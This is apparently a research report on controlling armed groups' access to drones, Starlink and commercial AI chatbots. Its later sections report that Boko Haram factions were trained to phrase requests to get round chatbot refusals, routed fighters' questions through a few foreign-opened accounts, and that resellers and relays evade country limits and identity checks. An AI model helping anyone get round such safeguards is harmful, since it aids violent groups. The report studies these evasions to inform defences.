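Prices are a rough test of whether the rules made drones scarce, since a shortage should push what armed groups pay well above the retail price. But Corey-Boulet and colleagues put the cost of the Sahel's armed drones at a few hundred dollars each in November 2026, more than three years after the first Chinese rules. That figure may leave out what smugglers charge, so prices could have risen modestly, but it rules out a serious shortage. Drones were also still spreading, and rebels in Ethiopia reportedly used them in an attack on the capital, Addis Ababa, in October 2026.

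The Missile Technology Control Regime, the main international agreement on drone exports, is an informal arrangement among 35 governments. Its strictest controls cover missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and a camera drone that flies a few kilometres falls far below those thresholds. The regime makes large military drones harder to buy, which matters for armed groups that rely on a state patron. But neither China, the main source of consumer drones, nor Iran, the Houthis' supplier, is a member. Clausen (2024), in *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, concluded that global regulation was failing to address the security risks of civilian drones, which more than 65 non-state actors were then known to possess.

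### Tracing parts and sanctioning buyers

When governments failed to stop a sale, investigators could sometimes trace it afterward. They photographed the serial numbers on a captured drone or its parts and asked the manufacturer who had bought them. They then asked each buyer in turn who had bought the goods next, until someone had no record or refused to answer. That was often where the goods had left the legal market.

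The Combating Terrorism Center's *Islamic State and Drones* (2018) used recovered drones in this way to trace the suppliers. It also traced purchases from the buyer's end, through IBACS, a group of front companies with a base in Britain that bought equipment for the Islamic State. Siful Sujan, who ran the network, moved to Syria and died there in an American air strike in December 2015. The drone programme peaked about a year later. Investigators had found an important buyer, but by then the group had other ways to get drones.

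Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, examined a drone model that the Houthis had presented as their own and concluded in 2017 that it came from Iran. In 2019 the United Nations panel of experts on Yemen reported German and Chinese engines in the group's long-range drones. It traced one German engine from the manufacturer to a company in Greece and from there to Iran. The manufacturer's records were accurate, but they named only the first buyer and did not cover the resale that sent the engine to Iran.

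Such findings help governments decide whom to sanction. The US Treasury has repeatedly frozen the assets of people and companies, some of them in China and Hong Kong, that it accused of obtaining drone parts for the Houthis. Sanctions deter banks and honest suppliers, so they probably raise the price of what the group buys. But they take months of investigation, and the owner of a small trading company can quickly register a new one. The Houthis kept launching drones at ships and at Israel despite years of sanctions and a United Nations arms embargo in place since 2015.

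Tracing is therefore too slow to prevent the first purchases, but it can show whether a group has a state patron, which the group and the patron often deny, and it can provide evidence for a prosecution. A seller also has more reason to check its customers if a published report may name it.

### Starlink in Sudan

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. A customer needs a paid account and a terminal, which is a small dish with a router. Because the signal comes from satellites, the terminal works where a government has switched off the telephone network or fighting has destroyed it. But all the traffic passes through SpaceX's system, and the company can stop serving a terminal at any time. This gives it far more control than DJI ever had over a drone after selling it.

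Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have been at war since April 2023. The army had the ordinary networks cut in areas under RSF control, so the RSF turned to Starlink, which has no licence in Sudan. Geeska reports that smuggling networks, mostly RSF-controlled, brought the terminals in. Starlink gave the RSF both military communications and a source of income. In 2024 an hour online in Darfur cost more than 3,000 Sudanese pounds, about $2.50, and as much as $6 in some areas. A local official in the city of al-Geneina charged anyone who sold Starlink access about $100 a year (Global Voices' *Starlink in Sudan* (2024)).

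In April 2024, after press investigations into smuggled terminals, SpaceX emailed customers in several African countries to warn that unauthorised terminals would stop working on 30 April. Two days later, Bloomberg journalists reported in TechCentral that some users in Sudan had lost their connection, while others noticed no change. Most of the Starlink shops in one part of Al-Jazeera state had closed, but a customer in Khartoum said that RSF soldiers were still running theirs. In South Africa, where the service was also unlicensed, 73 per cent of nearly 100 customers in an online poll said they could still connect.

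Aid organisations had asked SpaceX not to go through with the shutdown. In a joint statement published by the International Rescue Committee, 92 groups said that a nationwide blackout in February 2024 had left almost 30 million people without telephone or internet for more than a month. Families needed a connection to receive money from relatives abroad, and volunteers needed one to run soup kitchens. The groups acknowledged valid concerns about the warring parties' use of Starlink but argued that a shutdown would hurt civilians disproportionately.

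Starlink has since become Sudan's second-largest internet provider, according to Mitchell (2026). *It's Exam Season in Sudan, and That Means Internet Shutdowns* puts its share at zero in April 2025 and 27 per cent in March 2026, although the zero cannot be exact, because shops were already selling access in 2024. When the authorities ordered local networks shut down during school examinations in April 2026, Starlink traffic continued. By then, an hour of access in the town of Tawila in Darfur cost 1,000 to 1,500 pounds, on terminals that smugglers brought from Libya or Chad, according to Sudan Tribune's *Starlink offers fragile digital lifeline for Darfur's displaced* (2026). Enforcement had evidently not made access scarce. Starlink's share had grown, and prices had fallen even before adjusting for the collapse of the currency, although prices from two places are weak evidence.

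The RSF kept its connection throughout. When it captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025, its fighters took Starlink terminals from homes and a hospital. A displaced resident told Darfur24 that every combat vehicle now had one. This is one person's account, but Africa Intelligence's *Starlink proves to be double-edged sword for Hemeti* (2026) also describes the RSF using the terminals to run its operations. Hemeti is the RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo.

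The confiscations show that any partial cut can leave civilians with the shortage, because an armed group that loses some of its terminals can take replacements from them. Sharing a link is also dangerous. In October 2026 Médecins Sans Frontières asked the authorities in Central Darfur to remove Starlink networks from inside a hospital in Zalingei, as part of a request for better protection of its staff (allAfrica's *MSF Calls for Stronger Security Measures to Protect Its Work* (2026)).

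### Starlink in Myanmar

Myanmar's military has fully or partly blocked the internet in an estimated 131 townships, about two-fifths of the country. *In Myanmar, civilians bear consequences of Starlink cuts* (Freeman and Aung Naing Soe, 2026) describes a resistance fighter who, after receiving an online message that a fighter jet had taken off, passed the warning by walkie-talkie to loudspeakers in a village without internet. Hospitals, schools and journalists also rely on Starlink. SpaceX has no licence in Myanmar either, so people use terminals that they or a dealer registered in another country.

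SpaceX's first large shutdown of Starlink service was aimed at organised crime. Gangs running online fraud from compounds on Myanmar's border with Thailand had switched to Starlink as Thailand cut their cables and mobile signals. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* cites a count of 2,492 Starlink connections at eight of these compounds in April 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. In October 2025, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals, the same week that Myanmar's military announced it had seized 30 in a raid (Arab News' *SpaceX says ‘disabled’ 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers* (2025)).

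SpaceX blocked particular terminals, which was precise by the standards of such controls. It could do this because the compounds were large, fixed and visible from the air. SpaceX reportedly missed some terminals, and the fraud continued, according to PBS's *Myanmar has declared a zero tolerance policy for cyberscams*. The blocks probably raised the gangs' costs. But Fulcrum's *The Humanitarian Costs of Starlink’s Policy* reports that the gangs could afford more expensive connections, and that they split into smaller units and moved inland.

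In 2026 SpaceX tightened its rules for everyone who used Starlink outside the country of registration. It required these customers to submit a passport and a live portrait, and disabled the service if they did not (ISPreview's *Starlink asks some LEO satellite broadband customers to show passports* (2026)). It also closed Global Roam, the affordable plan that many people in Myanmar depended on. New customers could not join after 15 July, as the Mobile Internet Resource Center reported, and existing ones lost the service on 17 August. The new policy lets a terminal work abroad for only 30 consecutive days unless the customer moves the account or buys a more expensive plan, according to EU SEE's *SpaceX enforces stricter Starlink Roam policies, triggering widespread internet disruptions*.

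Starlink terminals across Myanmar's resistance-held areas began to stop working in early summer. DVB's *Starlink disruptions hit Myanmar amid crackdown on cyber scam hubs* (2026) reported service providers' estimate that SpaceX had deactivated more than 20 per cent of the country's active terminals. The cuts mainly affected terminals that had entered through northern Shan State, a suspected supply route for the fraud compounds. If SpaceX selected terminals by that route, it would also have cut off everyone else who bought from the same smugglers. In Karenni State, the resistance administration told DVB (2026) that users had received warnings to register with government identity documents, which is dangerous for people fighting the government.

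The 20 per cent figure is uncertain. Resistance groups, service providers and the free-expression group Athan have all used it, but they may be repeating one another, and only SpaceX knows how many terminals there are. Fulcrum estimates that 13 million people in Myanmar rely on Starlink and that one terminal can serve about 100. That implies at least 130,000 terminals. A fifth of them would be 26,000, roughly ten times as many as SpaceX disabled at the fraud compounds in 2025. Both of Fulcrum's estimates are rough, but most of the people who lost their connection were surely not criminals.

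Armed groups lost part of their communications too. A member of the People's Defence Force, the main resistance army, told DVB that their unit had backup systems, though none with Starlink's reach. The loss slowed the resistance but did not cut off its communications. Civilians had fewer alternatives. A terminal costs about $120 a month, or little more than a dollar per user when shared at full capacity, and community organisations cannot afford the more expensive plans. A coalition of 255 civil society groups wrote to SpaceX that nearly 800,000 pupils of online schools depended on the network (DVB).

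In November 2026, resistance fighters in Kani township learnt that the military was about to bomb a village school, but their warning arrived too late because the village had no internet. Eleven teachers and children died. About a month earlier, people in another village had received such a warning, left in time and escaped unhurt, according to a Burmese-language report by Radio Free Asia (2026). The military had cut off the bombed village long before the attack, and nothing in the report shows that SpaceX had disabled a terminal there. But each terminal that SpaceX does disable in these areas leaves more villages without a connection for receiving warnings.

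SpaceX's rules sorted users by whether they could pay and prove who they were. Rich criminals can easily pay, while villagers under a hostile government struggle to do either. More than 300 civil society organisations have therefore asked for a targeted way to cut off the fraud compounds and leave civilians connected. The Stimson Center similarly suggests that SpaceX work with investigators who can identify compounds by location. This could work for a fenced compound, but it would help much less against an armed group whose fighters use the same terminal as the village clinic.

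### When a short delay is worth having

The targets of these controls adapted in nearly every case here, as critics often point out, but a delay can still be valuable if it comes at the right moment. The best example comes from a war between states, in Ukraine. Russian forces had obtained Starlink terminals through unofficial imports and were using them to steer drones. On 2 February 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced a list of approved terminals, to which soldiers and civilians could add their own through a simple check, as The Insider describes. Three days later SpaceX cut off every terminal in the country that was not on the list.

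The cut blocked Russian units completely from one network, so they had to use older means of communication for several days. Some sources said this limited their activity. By 9 February they were receiving large numbers of substitute terminals, according to OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw. Few Ukrainian users lost service, because most had registered in time. An army that is ready to attack during such a disruption can take ground and hold it after the enemy's new equipment arrives.

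Delay is also useful in slower conflicts. The Islamic State's branch in West Africa had drones for more than four years before it carried out an armed attack with one, which gave Nigeria's army time to prepare. A control that delays such an attack by another six months may save lives even if the group eventually succeeds. The case for a control is weaker if the government doesn't use the extra time, or if the control cuts civilians off from air raid warnings. By this standard, DJI's zones were worth having despite their small effect, but the broad cuts in Myanmar probably were not.

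Governments that want a company to be able to cut their enemies off from a live service must accept that it can cut them off too, a risk that did not arise with the drones. In October 2026 Ukrainian officials and volunteers complained that SpaceX had restricted their army's Starlink terminals without warning and slowed the drones that relied on them (Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026)). Service later returned to normal, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said that Kyiv had violated the terms of use (CNA's *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal, Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026)).

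### Few suppliers, a live connection and an identifiable buyer

Three features explain most of the difference between these results.

| Control | Alternatives for the target | Live connection | Could the supplier tell who the user was? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI's no-fly zones, 2017 | Other brands, home-built drones | No | Only if the user asked for an exemption | A small delay at most |
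| DJI's sales stop, 2022 | Resellers in other countries | No | Only the first buyer | A longer supply route |
| Sanctions on the Houthis' suppliers | Many makers of parts, new trading companies | No | Only afterwards, by tracing | A trail, and probably higher prices |
| Starlink notices in Sudan, 2024 | Few | Yes | Rarely | Patchy interruptions |
| Starlink cuts in Myanmar, 2025–26 | Few, and expensive | Yes | At fraud compounds, but seldom elsewhere | Partial loss of service, mostly for civilians |
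| Ukraine's list of terminals, 2026 | Few at first, more within days | Yes | Yes, because the government vouched for its users | A complete block of one network and days of disruption |

Restrictions work better when there are few suppliers, because a customer cut off by one has nowhere else to buy. DJI's large share of the drone market did not give it enough control to cut buyers off, because thousands of shops sell its products and other companies sell the parts. SpaceX has more control over satellite internet for now, but the Stimson Center names two established competitors in Asia, and Amazon and several Chinese companies plan their own services. In a few years, a group that SpaceX cuts off may just switch to another provider.

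A live connection lets the supplier act after the sale, and again when the target adapts, but the supplier may choose not to. SpaceX had the same technical power in Sudan as in Ukraine, but two years after its warning, its service in Sudan was larger than ever. This may be partly because the company had good reason to hesitate, as 92 organisations had told it that a shutdown would harm civilians.

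The hardest part of controlling sales in a civil war is identifying the buyer. Ukraine's list of approved terminals worked because SpaceX trusted the government, and the government knew which terminals belonged to its own side. In Myanmar and Sudan, the authorities who would normally vouch for users are fighting the war and would be unlikely to approve a terminal for a clinic in rebel territory. A passport check does not solve this problem because it identifies only the person who opened the account, not the hundred people who might share the connection.

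Companies that host frontier AI models can ban accounts, which works somewhat like Starlink cutting off service, but they have the same difficulty knowing who is behind an account. Open-weight models have no live connection to cut, so the computer chips that run them are one of the few things governments can still control.

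## How armed groups have used commercial chatbots

The best evidence that an armed group has used commercial chatbots in its military work comes from north-eastern Nigeria. Former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009, told the researcher Antonia Juelich that both of its factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. American companies run all of these services except DeepSeek, which is Chinese. Anyone can sign up for them, so armed groups don't need smugglers to get them, as they do for drones and satellite terminals.

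Evidence of AI use in civil wars varies widely in strength. A use counts as observed if outsiders have the output, such as a broadcast, or a provider's record of the account. It counts as reported if people from the group have described it, and as inferred if an analyst has concluded from other facts that it probably happened. Almost everything known about chatbots in Nigeria's war is reported, but the accounts are detailed enough to trace how a group went from its first training session to routine use.

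### Fifty-seven interviews with former members

Boko Haram's two rival factions are ISWAP, the Islamic State's branch around Lake Chad, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS), which many news reports call Boko Haram. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the conflict has led to about 43,000 deaths and 3.1 million displaced people.

The Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published Juelich's report, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, on 10 July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. That is about two per person, which allowed some chance to go back over details. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Their rank matters because ordinary fighters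 generally had no access to the chatbots and could only have passed on what they had heard. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says the interviews were possible only after almost a decade of work on the group.

Published accounts differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. The later dates are almost certainly right, because Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, writes of interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026. The earlier dates fit the period the interviewees described. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* says their accounts cover the use of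 AI in 2023 and 2024, and only one person could speak about 2025.

The delay limits what the study can show, because most interviewees were recalling events from a year or more earlier and describing models that the companies have since replaced.

### Trainers, laptops and paid accounts

The Islamic State began training ISWAP to use AI in about 2023, online and in person at several places. Former members described repeated visits by foreign operatives between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across ISWAP's territory attended one session, and an interviewee recalled trainers projecting a chatbot onto a big screen. The trainers taught commanders how to phrase requests and deal with refusals. Commanders could also ask them for help afterwards when a chatbot would not answer.

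JAS also received training, but through other jihadist contacts, so the Islamic State was not the only organisation passing on these skills. The accounts are more credible because members of two hostile factions with separate teachers described much the same thing.

Some outside evidence supports the presence of foreigners. Former ISWAP members called the trainers "white guys", and *Caucasian Foreign Fighters Confirmed in ISWAP's Ranks in Nigeria* (Zenn, 2026) cites photographs published by ISWAP and an arrest by Cameroonian forces as signs of such fighters in the group. The photographs show that people of this description could reach ISWAP's camps, but they do not show anyone teaching the use of AI.

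The trainers also supplied laptops with encryption software, set up accounts and provided paid subscriptions. The sums were probably small. A standard subscription to a leading chatbot costs about $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is roughly the price of one armed drone in the Sahel. In the terms of Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the financial intensity was very low, and the effort went into organisation.

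Both factions then set up specialist AI teams of five to 20 people, who worked behind the front line. The teams questioned the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained others. They also managed accounts and subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria.

Leaders let only a few trusted people use chatbots. A fighter with a question passed it to a commander or a member of the AI team, who consulted a chatbot and sent back the answer. According to Small Wars Journal, leaders restricted access to keep oversight. A movement that kills suspected informers also has reason to worry about fighters with private internet connections. The restriction must also have slowed the answers and made it harder for ordinary fighters to learn for themselves.

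This arrangement resembles the special drone units that many armed groups have formed. Juelich argues that the teams allow the capability to outlast any one member. That is plausible, but an air strike or a defection could still remove most of what a team of five knows. The drone programmes in Mali showed how much could depend on one experienced man.

These groups needed visiting instructors to help them use chatbots, although the products are designed for anyone with a phone. Cronin, who counts simple forms of AI among the technologies that people can use without understanding them, would not have predicted this. The safeguards are probably part of the explanation. A fighter needs no training to ask a chatbot how to repair an engine, but the training covered requests that the services refuse. If so, the safeguards did make chatbots harder for these groups to use, giving them a reason to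 get a coach and spare accounts. A group with rich and experienced allies could evidently get both.

AI teams also make it harder for chatbot companies to identify the people they most want to exclude. A team sends the questions of hundreds of fighters through a few accounts, which someone in another country may have opened and paid for. The company cannot directly see the fighters, much as SpaceX could not see who was sharing a Starlink terminal.

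### What the factions used chatbots for

Former members described uses before, during and after operations:

- Weapons support, including the identification and maintenance of captured equipment, and work on explosives and armed drones.
- Planning, including tactics and the number of fighters to send.
- Logistics and vehicles.
- Operational security, meaning the protection of the group's own plans and communications.
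- Review of what had gone wrong in an attack.

Much of this use is ordinary problem-solving. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that the chatbots served as an "operational assistant" for whatever questions came up. Rebecca Hersman, a national security specialist the newspaper also interviewed, had reached a similar conclusion in separate research. Juelich also argues that public debate has focused too much on biological and chemical weapons and too little on this everyday support.

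Some of these uses are harder to prevent than others. An insurgent's question about vehicle repair looks the same as a farmer's, and no sensible provider would refuse it. The services were supposed to refuse requests for help with explosives. Interviewees said the services sometimes did, but described the restrictions as "manageable rather than prohibitive", as quoted in ADF Magazine. These accounts are weak evidence of how current safeguards would perform.

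Some former members also said that the group was open to using weapons that cause mass casualties. Neither faction has acquired any, and the former members described only conventional uses of AI. Kempkey and colleagues argue that interest in such weapons often does not lead to their use, because knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle and because groups with close ties to the local population risk losing recruits, resources and legitimacy if they kill indiscriminately. That risk probably restrains JAS less, which ISS's *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* describes as excelling in predatory attacks and kidnapping for ransom. But JAS would still need materials, facilities and trained staff that a chatbot cannot supply.

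### How much the chatbots helped

The interviewees had no doubt that AI had made them more effective, and described stronger explosives, fewer casualties in their own ranks and better-coordinated attacks. One former fighter recalled an operation in which 60 of 200 men died, and said the group had since learnt, with the help of AI, that a much smaller force was sometimes better.

Such accounts cannot establish uplift, the help a model gives beyond what the same person could get from ordinary public sources in similar time, because the former fighters compared chatbots with their own earlier practice. "Trial and error can kill you," one told Juelich. A chatbot may well be better than trial and error, but so is a manual, a video or an experienced comrade. The commander who had lost 60 men had a strong reason to try smaller units regardless of any chatbot's advice. Juelich does not measure the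 improvement and, according to HSToday, does not claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI.

ASIS International quotes a stronger passage from the same report, in which improvements in several areas at once "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks". If this means that AI was responsible for those improvements, it goes well beyond what interviews can support. ISWAP's armed drone attacks began only after the Islamic State's drone trainers arrived in late 2024, and its best-known simultaneous attacks came in October 2025. By then most of the interviewees had left, and the trainers are enough to explain much of the change.

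Jihadists in Nigeria had long used the internet and the knowledge of experienced commanders, but Juelich told AFP, in an interview that eNCA published, that the step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions that chatbots offered were new. This advantage over manuals should be greatest for captured equipment that nobody in the group knows how to use.

In the story that newspapers repeated most often, former ISWAP members said they had used AI to learn how to ride motorcycles across the trenches that the Nigerian army had dug around its bases. The idea came from a film. A chatbot may have helped the fighters find a technique faster, but they succeeded only after developing the skill through repeated practice.

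ISWAP could also have copied its wider use of motorcycles from the Islamic State's Sahelian branch. Jamestown Foundation's *ISWAP Raids in Northeastern Nigeria Upset Regional Status Quo* describes a 2025 raid on Buni Gari in which ISWAP used motorcycles instead of its usual heavier vehicles, and notes that the Sahelian branch had fought that way before. Zenn reports growing tactical exchanges between the two branches. A method that appears soon after a group starts using chatbots may therefore have come from neighbouring groups instead.

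The available evidence also doesn't show how much AI contributed to ISWAP's overall success. *Unseen advances, quiet offensives* (Samuel, 2025) reports that the group overran at least 16 military bases in the first half of 2025, after the period when former members say the AI teams were at work. But the factions' attacks generally followed careful spying by their own informants, according to ISS, and ISWAP had also gained armed drones and foreign fighters.

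Defectors have reasons to distort their accounts. A former commander may prefer to credit a chatbot with bombs he helped build, or may tell a researcher the dramatic stories the researcher seems to want. Defectors are also not a representative sample of members, and may have left because they were less committed or less successful than those who stayed. However, the interviewees had little to gain from describing mundane uses such as vehicle maintenance, and members of rival factions are unlikely to have invented the same teams and access rules.

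Better evidence probably exists, but it is split between the companies, which have account records, and intelligence agencies, which may have captured laptops. Hersman has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine such material. If a seized laptop matched a provider's logs, part of the Nigerian case would be directly observed rather than only reported. The match would show only what the group had asked and what the chatbot had answered, and measuring the effect on attacks would be harder.

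### Generated media and the evidence from other wars

Outsiders can observe propaganda because groups publish it. The Islamic State has a video series called News Harvest in which AI-generated presenters read reports of its operations, according to ADF Magazine (2026). An analyst quoted in the magazine says one person can now do in hours what once took a team of writers, editors, translators and narrators weeks or months. This helps a group that has lost most of its territory and many of its media staff. It is unclear whether the videos recruit more people, since viewers already had plenty of jihadist propaganda.

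Generated media has also appeared in Sudan's war. In October 2023 the BBC reported that an anonymous TikTok account had posted dozens of recordings that faked the voice of Omar al-Bashir, the president whom the army removed in 2019. The clips drew hundreds of thousands of views. They are evidence that someone used voice cloning to influence opinion about the war six months after it began, but not that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) or the army did so. Supporters abroad can make such clips with the same cheap tools, and each side benefits from blaming the other for a forgery. Any claim that the RSF runs its own programme of generated media therefore needs further evidence, such as an account traced to the group or testimony from an insider.

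The most serious case outside Nigeria concerns the Houthis. GNET (2026), published by a research network on extremism and technology, links them to a weapons-development cell that Anthropic disclosed in a September 2026 report on misuse of its models. The article names Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software. A provider's disclosure is in one respect better evidence than an interview, because the company can examine what users asked, but it is less certain who those users were.

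The title of the GNET article suggests that AI lets such groups do without expertise. The Houthis are a poor test of that idea because they already had long-range drones, Iranian designs and people trained by Iran. An agent could therefore speed up the work of engineers who knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer. A group without engineers might get much less from the same account.

The evidence from other Islamic State branches is slight. The Counter Extremism Project notes that a media outlet linked to the branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan ran an article on AI chatbots in its English-language magazine. The article is evidence of interest, and perhaps of a wish to instruct sympathisers, but not of use in fighting. Juelich argues that training like ISWAP's has probably reached other branches, because the Islamic State spreads technical skills across its network. This is a reasonable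 inference, since the organisation sent drone trainers to Lake Chad and online lessons are even easier to repeat.

| War or group | Use of AI | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISWAP and JAS, Nigeria | Planning, weapons support, logistics, security and review | Reported | Interviews with 27 former members |
| ISWAP and JAS, Nigeria | Better results in combat because of AI | Reported, but nobody has measured it | The same interviews |
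| Islamic State | Videos with generated presenters | Observed | The published videos |
| Other Islamic State branches | Training similar to ISWAP's | Inferred | The organisation's habit of sharing skills |
| Houthis, Yemen | Weapons development with a coding agent | Observed use, less certain attribution | Anthropic's disclosure |
| Sudan | Cloned voice of a former president | Observed, but from an unknown source | The published recordings |

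Most of the groups in this table are jihadist or have a state sponsor. Much less is known about separatists, secular rebels and militias. This gap may reflect where people have looked, since terrorism researchers focus on jihadists and Western governments fund that work. The resistance groups in Myanmar, which learnt to build drones from strangers online, would be natural users of chatbots. At least one of them has probably tried one, but that is also an inference.

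### The case for scepticism

Sceptics have argued for years that terrorism researchers exaggerate the importance of new technology. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke object to the assumption that violent extremists adopt new technologies quickly and skilfully, which they call technological determinism. The slow and uneven spread of armed drones supports their objection, and al-Shabaab is the clearest example.

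David Wells argued in 2025 that terrorist groups were adopting AI slowly. Groups have good reasons to be slow, since their existing methods are cheap and familiar, and an untested method can kill their own members or reveal their location. If they use a hosted chatbot, an American company also keeps a record of the conversation. GNET similarly found in June 2025 that terrorist groups' use of AI in Africa was only emerging and showed "little sophistication". It cited ISWAP's use of AI to edit videos and written messages.

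Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argued in May 2026 that AI makes terrorists more efficient but does not transform what they do. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden, also thinks that AI improves existing tactics but creates no new forms of terrorism, according to Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026). On this view, a group's success still depends on money, fighters, weapons, territory and local support, and better answers to technical questions help only where a lack of answers was holding the group back.

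The Nigerian case is strong evidence against the claim of slow adoption. The Islamic State was teaching ISWAP to use tools like ChatGPT in about 2023, roughly a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ISWAP's first dated use of a drone came about seven years after the Phantom went on sale. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the drone date comes from a documented incident, while the AI date comes from former members, who can recall training that no outsider noticed. Similar interviews about drones might have revealed earlier experiments too.

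Both factions also moved quickly from first use to routine use. They appear to have had AI teams at work by 2024 or soon after, at most about two years after the first training. Three of the groups with drones took about as long, so easier access may not have shortened this step, although routine use is less demanding for a team with laptops than for pilots under fire.

The interviews also undermine the belief that jihadists use AI almost entirely for propaganda, which was based largely on material that outsiders could see online. If the former members are right, ISWAP already had specialists advising its commanders when GNET described its use of AI as unsophisticated, and researchers had no easy way to know. The lack of such reports from other wars is therefore weak evidence that nothing similar is happening there.

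The interviews do little, however, to contradict the sceptics' view of AI's effects. Former members described Boko Haram getting better at what it already did, with the same kinds of weapons and targets. CSIS also correctly predicted that groups would depend on commercial models instead of building their own, but it expected opportunistic use, which does not fit well with dedicated teams and paid accounts. Klein has called AI a "force multiplier", and the interviews don't show a larger effect than that.

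Broekaert and Clarke's warning against determinism also still holds. According to ASIS International, the report describes Boko Haram as one of the most adaptable armed groups, and it had a wealthy international network behind it, so two of its factions are not representative of the more than 380 groups in the Red Cross survey. The warning is consistent with growing use. Small Wars Journal reports that Broekaert and a colleague, Webber, documented a marked rise during 2025 in terrorist plots that involved commercial AI tools. Most plots by individuals or small cells have nothing to do with civil wars, but they show the same shift from using AI for propaganda to using it for planning.

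The modest efficiency gains that sceptics describe could matter more to an insurgent group, which fights all year, than to a terrorist cell that may plan only one attack. Samuel counts more than 300 incidents in north-eastern Nigeria and the Lake Chad basin in the first part of 2025. Slightly lower losses over that many engagements could leave a group with noticeably more experienced fighters. Governments can use the same chatbots in the same ways, and they have more staff and money, which may offset some of the advantage. But the Nigerian army would have to organise itself to use them, and armies have been slow to change in the past.

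Whether the sceptics' view of the effects holds will depend on the models as well as the groups. The former members were mostly describing the chatbots of 2024. Companies now sell far more capable ones, including agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves, and have changed their safeguards. The interviews are therefore a dated guide to the help a group could get today and the requests a provider would refuse.

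## Misuse safeguards on models run by their developers

Leading AI providers use several safeguards against misuse. They check where customers are and sometimes ask for proof of identity. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and separate programs screen requests and answers. Staff and software also look for suspicious accounts, close them and occasionally report them to the authorities.

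The companies did not build these layers mainly with insurgents in mind. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, compared the documents in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI set out their rules. All three companies ban terrorist use in their usage policies, but none treats terrorism as a distinct danger in its risk framework, the document that covers the most serious dangers. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists only as people who might seek chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Heath, who tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic as a consultant, wants regular tests devoted to terrorism. The omission suggests that the everyday work of an armed group gets less attention than rarer and deadlier threats, but it does not prove that safeguards are missing, since a company can screen for bomb-making without listing terrorism as a separate danger in its framework.

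### Country limits and identity checks

Whether people in a civil war may use a chatbot depends a good deal on which company runs it. In mid-2026 OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* included Yemen, Sudan, Somalia, Mali, Myanmar, Libya, Afghanistan and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* listed none of them that spring. Neither company served Syria, but both served Nigeria, Niger, Chad and Cameroon, the four countries around Lake Chad. These country limits therefore would not have kept Boko Haram's factions from either product.

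Developers enforce country limits using indirect signs of a customer's location, such as their internet connection and payment method. OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that it will block anyone who uses a payment method from an unsupported country. An account opened abroad may not reveal that its user is in such a country. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that the weapons-development cell in Yemen used Claude, even though Anthropic does not offer it there.

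The same report describes a large grey market in access to AI models. One account was a relay that a reseller ran for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, reached Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The market's known customers are companies, scientists and fraudsters. No published case shows an armed group buying from it, though resellers have supplied such groups with drones and satellite terminals.

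Country limits do most of their harm to ordinary people. A clinic in Darfur or a teacher in northern Mali loses access to Claude just as local fighters do, but is less likely than the fighters to have a contact abroad who can open an account. The limits can also affect travellers. OpenAI acknowledges that people may get an error after they return from an unlisted country, which could happen to an aid worker back from Syria.

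According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks customers for identification only in some cases, such as when they want certain capabilities or during routine checks. They must present an original government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital documents or temporary paper ones, which may be the only documents a displaced family has.

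The identity checks have the same weakness as SpaceX's passport rule for Starlink, because an armed group's AI team needs only one helper with a valid document, and that helper can live in any country on the list. The checks are more useful after a ban, because each new account then requires another willing person.

### What the models refuse

Developers train a model on examples of harmful requests until it usually declines them. Whether it declines depends on the text of the conversation, including the user's stated purpose, which the model cannot verify. Some users get around refusals, as former Boko Haram members said they did.

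The most relevant test comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, which announced the results in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* on 1 July 2026. It put nearly 2,500 questions to 27 models, or about 90 to each. The questions covered 26 of the 152 types of misuse on its list (the announcement says 151). Each was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. To judge uplift, the testers compared the answers with the results of equivalent web searches.

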